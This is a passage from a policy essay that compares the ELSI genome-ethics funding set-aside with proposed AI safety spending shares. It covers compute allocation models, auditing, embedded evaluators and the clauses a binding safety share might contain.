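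The think tank IFP would wait for evidence of danger, and suggests setting thresholds for AI systems that do AI research themselves. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move resources into making such research safer or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Such a rule avoids spending on risks that never appear. The ELSI experience counts somewhat against waiting, because the program took six years to get from a call for cystic fibrosis studies to a conference that could use them.

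### How the terms compare

A percentage is only one of the terms that decide what a share achieves. Six others matter too, and the ELSI set-aside and the two best-known AI shares differ on all but the last:

| | ELSI set-aside | Bengio and colleagues' third | OpenAI's 20 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, through the genome center's budget | Technology companies and public funders | OpenAI |
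| What binds them | A federal law since 1993 | Nothing | The company's own promise |
| Denominator | The center's appropriation in the law, extramural research in practice | AI research budgets | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Qualifying work | Ethical and legal issues, with social ones in practice | Technical safety research, testing for dangers, ethical use | Aligning superintelligence |
| Who awards the money | The center's director, after outside review | Each company or funder | OpenAI's managers |
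| Who must act on findings | Nobody | Nobody, under the share itself | Nobody |

Congress funded both genome science and genome ethics, so spending more on ethics left less for science. An AI developer also has customers, whose requests run on the same chips as its research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asked whether the compute for safety should come from customers or capability research. Gan considered a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety. If the developer cuts customers' share, new models arrive on schedule but people get less use out of the current ones. If it cuts capability research, safety researchers gain time before each new model, but customers wait longer for it. The delay is proportionally smaller than the cut, because Gan assumes that halving the compute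 for capability research slows it by only about 29 percent.

Where the safety compute should come from depends largely on whether the developer's research chips could serve customers as soon as it reaches its goal. If they could, a delay would harm customers a lot, and taking the safety compute from customers to begin with would do less harm. If they could not, a delay would do little harm, and capability research should contribute compute too. In Gan's main scenario, moving compute from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent for someone who starts out less worried. These results depend on assumed risks, so they don't measure how dangerous AI is. But they suggest that a demand for a safety share should specify where the compute comes from, which neither the call for a third nor OpenAI's pledge did.

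Whether the share was binding made the biggest practical difference. Senator Gore needed only a hearing in 1989 to get ethics money from the Energy Department, because Congress controlled its budget. When senators asked OpenAI about its pledge in 2024, the company could reply with a letter. A developer funded by revenue and investment has much less reason to fear a hearing. A voluntary AI share is therefore weaker than Watson's was even before the 1993 law.

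The genome center's director had the final say on ELSI grants, but outside reviewers scored them and the researchers worked at universities. OpenAI's managers decided how much compute their own employees got. Those employees also had more to lose than ELSI grantees did. Kahn reported that people leaving the company had to sign agreements that let it cancel their vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and was changing the documents. Several of Kahn's sources still insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares.

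A funder outside the developer could avoid this problem. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, reported in October that Nvidia, which makes most of the leading AI chips, had promised British safety researchers $250 million of compute over five years. The researchers would use it through Nvidia's own cloud partners, and the two sides had not yet agreed on anything. The sum is fixed, at about $50 million a year, so it won't grow with Nvidia's sales, and the company profits from faster AI development. Funding from a tax would be more independent. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. A public agency could then award the money through peer review, much as Britain's social science council did for genomics.

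### What five percent would add

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on research: $14 billion on computing, $4 billion on staff and $2 billion on everything else. A 5 percent safety share would be $1 billion if it applied to all research spending, $700 million if it applied only to computing and $200 million if it applied only to staff. If the company already spends $800 million on work that qualifies, the largest share would require it to spend only $200 million more. Either of the smaller shares would require no new spending, provided the company could count all of its existing work toward it.

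The ranking can change if the company may count only spending of the same kind. Safety work tends to need a lot of people and relatively little computing. Say the $800 million consists of $300 million for computing, $400 million for staff and $100 million for other costs:

| 5 percent of | Required | Already spent | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research ($20 billion) | $1 billion | $800 million | $200 million |
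| Computing ($14 billion) | $700 million | $300 million | $400 million |
| Staff ($4 billion) | $200 million | $400 million | None |

The share of computing now costs the developer twice as much as the share of its whole research budget, although it appears smaller, so an advocate who picked the largest total would have made the wrong choice.

A low required share would change almost nothing for a developer that already does safety work. Anthropic estimated that safety took up 6 percent of its research compute in July 2026, so a 5 percent floor would have required nothing new from it. The ELSI program did not have this problem at the start, since NIH's genome office was spending nothing on ethics when Watson spoke. A third of the hypothetical developer's budget would be $6.7 billion, more than eight times what it spends on safety now. That requirement would certainly change the developer's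 behavior, but it might struggle to find enough good projects and researchers in the first few years.

The definition of qualifying work matters just as much. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If the hypothetical developer monitored all its research computing at that rate, monitoring would take up about $2.3 billion of the $14 billion, more than twice the largest 5 percent share, and would fund no new safety experiments. Monitoring may well prevent more harm than research in the short run, but a company has to do it anyway, just as a laboratory has to pay for fire alarms, and a share that counts such costs will add little knowledge.

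### Where the comparison holds

The ELSI record's best support for an AI share is evidence that steady money can build a field. The program created a community of scholars where almost none had existed, and NIH could later draw on those scholars for advice on brain research. Starting early helped, because the most useful studies took years to appear.

This argument was stronger for AI in 2023 than it is now. Leading developers have safety teams, and independent groups test their models, so a share would enlarge an existing field. Funding may still be worth more early than late. Gan finds that developers should usually front-load safety compute relative to the compute that serves customers, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. That counts against ptd's plan to wait for a score of 205, and even more against a pledge that lets a company leave most of the spending to the final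 year.

A binding share also protects unpopular work from internal politics. The compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on quarterly decisions and on the standing of one of the team's leaders. The ELSI program survived Watson's departure, a bitter dispute over its working group, and the end of the genome project because the director had to spend the money on ethics proposals. OpenAI's experience is probably the strongest argument for making a safety share binding.

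### Where it breaks down

ELSI researchers mostly studied how insurers, employers, doctors and others would use genetic information. They did not need NIH's sequencing machines, and their findings did not make the machines faster. AI safety research is largely technical. Bengio and colleagues' list includes making models reliable in unfamiliar situations, understanding their inner workings, and detecting answers that are false but convincing. This work often requires a developer's best models, which are usually available only to its own staff.

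One advantage of doing safety research inside an AI company is that the researcher may work down the hall from the people training the next model, whereas ELSI findings often had no way to reach anyone who could act on them. The ELSI program also had more success when its experts talked to colleagues who could change their own practice. But a researcher inside the company also depends on those colleagues, who may not listen when safety would slow them down. The genome project's leaders, for example, departed from their own guidance on DNA donors once they were racing a private company.

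The other difference is that safety research can make AI more powerful. The Superalignment team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute. Such a system could probably do much other AI research too, so funding the team might have sped up the development it was meant to make safe, whereas no ELSI grant posed a similar risk.

In Gan's model, a regulator who sets a constant share before knowing how well safety research works does almost as well as one who picks a constant share with full knowledge. This is encouraging for anyone who, like Watson, has to name a number early. The result doesn't hold when safety work also improves capabilities, because the regulator then doesn't know how much the share will speed up development.

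One solution is to define capability research strictly. The full version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Each company would log every computing job with its owner, purpose and data. AI systems and people would then classify the jobs, and an outside auditor would check the results. The company would publish its totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had counted as harmless.

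This is much more precise than anything in the ELSI law, but it has weaknesses. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep errors to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error is larger than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example. A strict definition would also exclude some of the most valuable safety work, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful too. That strictness makes sense for a cap on capability research, but a safety share might work better if it counted mixed projects at half their cost or put them in a separate category.

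The closest AI counterpart to ELSI research is the study of how AI affects jobs, privacy and public life. OpenAI's pledge did not cover this research, and its announcement mentioned economic disruption, bias and misuse only as the subjects of other work. Bengio and colleagues included ethical use in the one-third share they proposed, but did not say how much of the share it should get. If technical safety and social research compete for one share, the technical work will probably get most of it, because it is more useful to the developer. The genome center preferred clinical research to economics and philosophy for a similar reason.

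Dolan and colleagues ask whether policy in the public interest can exist within a set-aside from the genome center's own budget. The question is harder for a company. The genome center was a public agency with a duty to serve patients, and it couldn't profit from finding its science safe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

AI developers have recently offered outsiders access to internal records, which the ELSI program lacked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described a plan to embed evaluators from several organizations. They would see about as much as the company's own risk assessment teams, check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as the division of compute. In October 2026, the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models,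 had begun working with access similar to that of Anthropic's own staff. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other groups.

An evaluator with the right records could have found out in a few weeks whether OpenAI was on course to honor its 20 percent pledge, which university researchers could not have done with a generous grant alone. But access doesn't give an evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in a model the people, compute or years needed to discover a remedy. Bengio and colleagues asked for both funding and access in the same paper, which called for the third of research budgets and for regulators to make developers give outside auditors on-site access from the start of a model's development.

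The new arrangements give evaluators more independence than the ELSI working group had. Francis Collins could veto the group's anthology in 1996, whereas Anthropic has agreed not to veto METR's reports, although it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors can also publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Both companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators could lose it, much as the working group's members could lose their positions if the director lost patience with them.

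In its first big assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that Anthropic would also have bought more research compute to keep up with its faster researchers, and that allowing for this brought AI's share below half. If that is right, a limit on research compute would slow development more than METR's figures imply.

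Outsiders could have this argument because METR had inside access and published a figure. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the case. Evaluators can tell the public whether a company is spending its safety share as promised, but they are less able to show their evidence when it is commercially valuable.

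### Clauses for a demand

A demand for an AI safety share could avoid many of the ELSI program's problems by settling the terms in advance. It should contain at least these clauses:

1. The share applies to a named total in each year, such as all research spending including computing at cost. The ELSI law left room for two readings of "5 percent," and OpenAI's pledge left room for several more.
2. The company publishes what it already spends, and the share is high enough to require more. It must spend a minimum amount every year, so it can't leave most of the total to the end.
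3. Qualifying work excludes routine monitoring, product testing and legal compliance. Projects that also improve capabilities go in a separate category, and part of the share goes to research on social effects.
4. Outside reviewers award a fixed part of the money to researchers who don't work for the developer, and the developer has no final say. These researchers also get access to its models, since money alone won't let them study systems they can't use.
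5. Researchers can publish without approval. The developer can ask to remove security details, but an outside party decides disputes. The working group had no such procedure in 1996, and its chair resigned.
6. The share also pays for the people who run the program and explain its findings, with a limit on these costs. The ELSI floor protects grants but not staff.
7. A named executive or regulator must answer major findings in writing within a set time, and must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation. Congress's complaint in 1992 that no process would use the ELSI results is the best reason for this clause.
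8. An independent auditor checks the totals and a sample of projects every year, and there is a penalty for falling short. Only someone outside the company can grant a waiver, because a developer could otherwise discourage applicants and then report a shortage of good proposals.
9. After about five years, an outside body reviews the percentage against an estimate of what the research needs. It starts from the developer's important safety decisions and asks whether the funded work affected them.

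Few developers would accept all of this voluntarily. Watson could start his share with one sentence because he attached no conditions, and Congress added a legal minimum more than four years later. An advocate could likewise accept a vague pledge from an AI company and ask for terms afterward, but the terms might never come. Because Congress doesn't control the company's budget, the clauses on a yearly minimum and an outside audit are probably the ones to insist on from the start. Without them, nobody can tell whether the other clauses matter.
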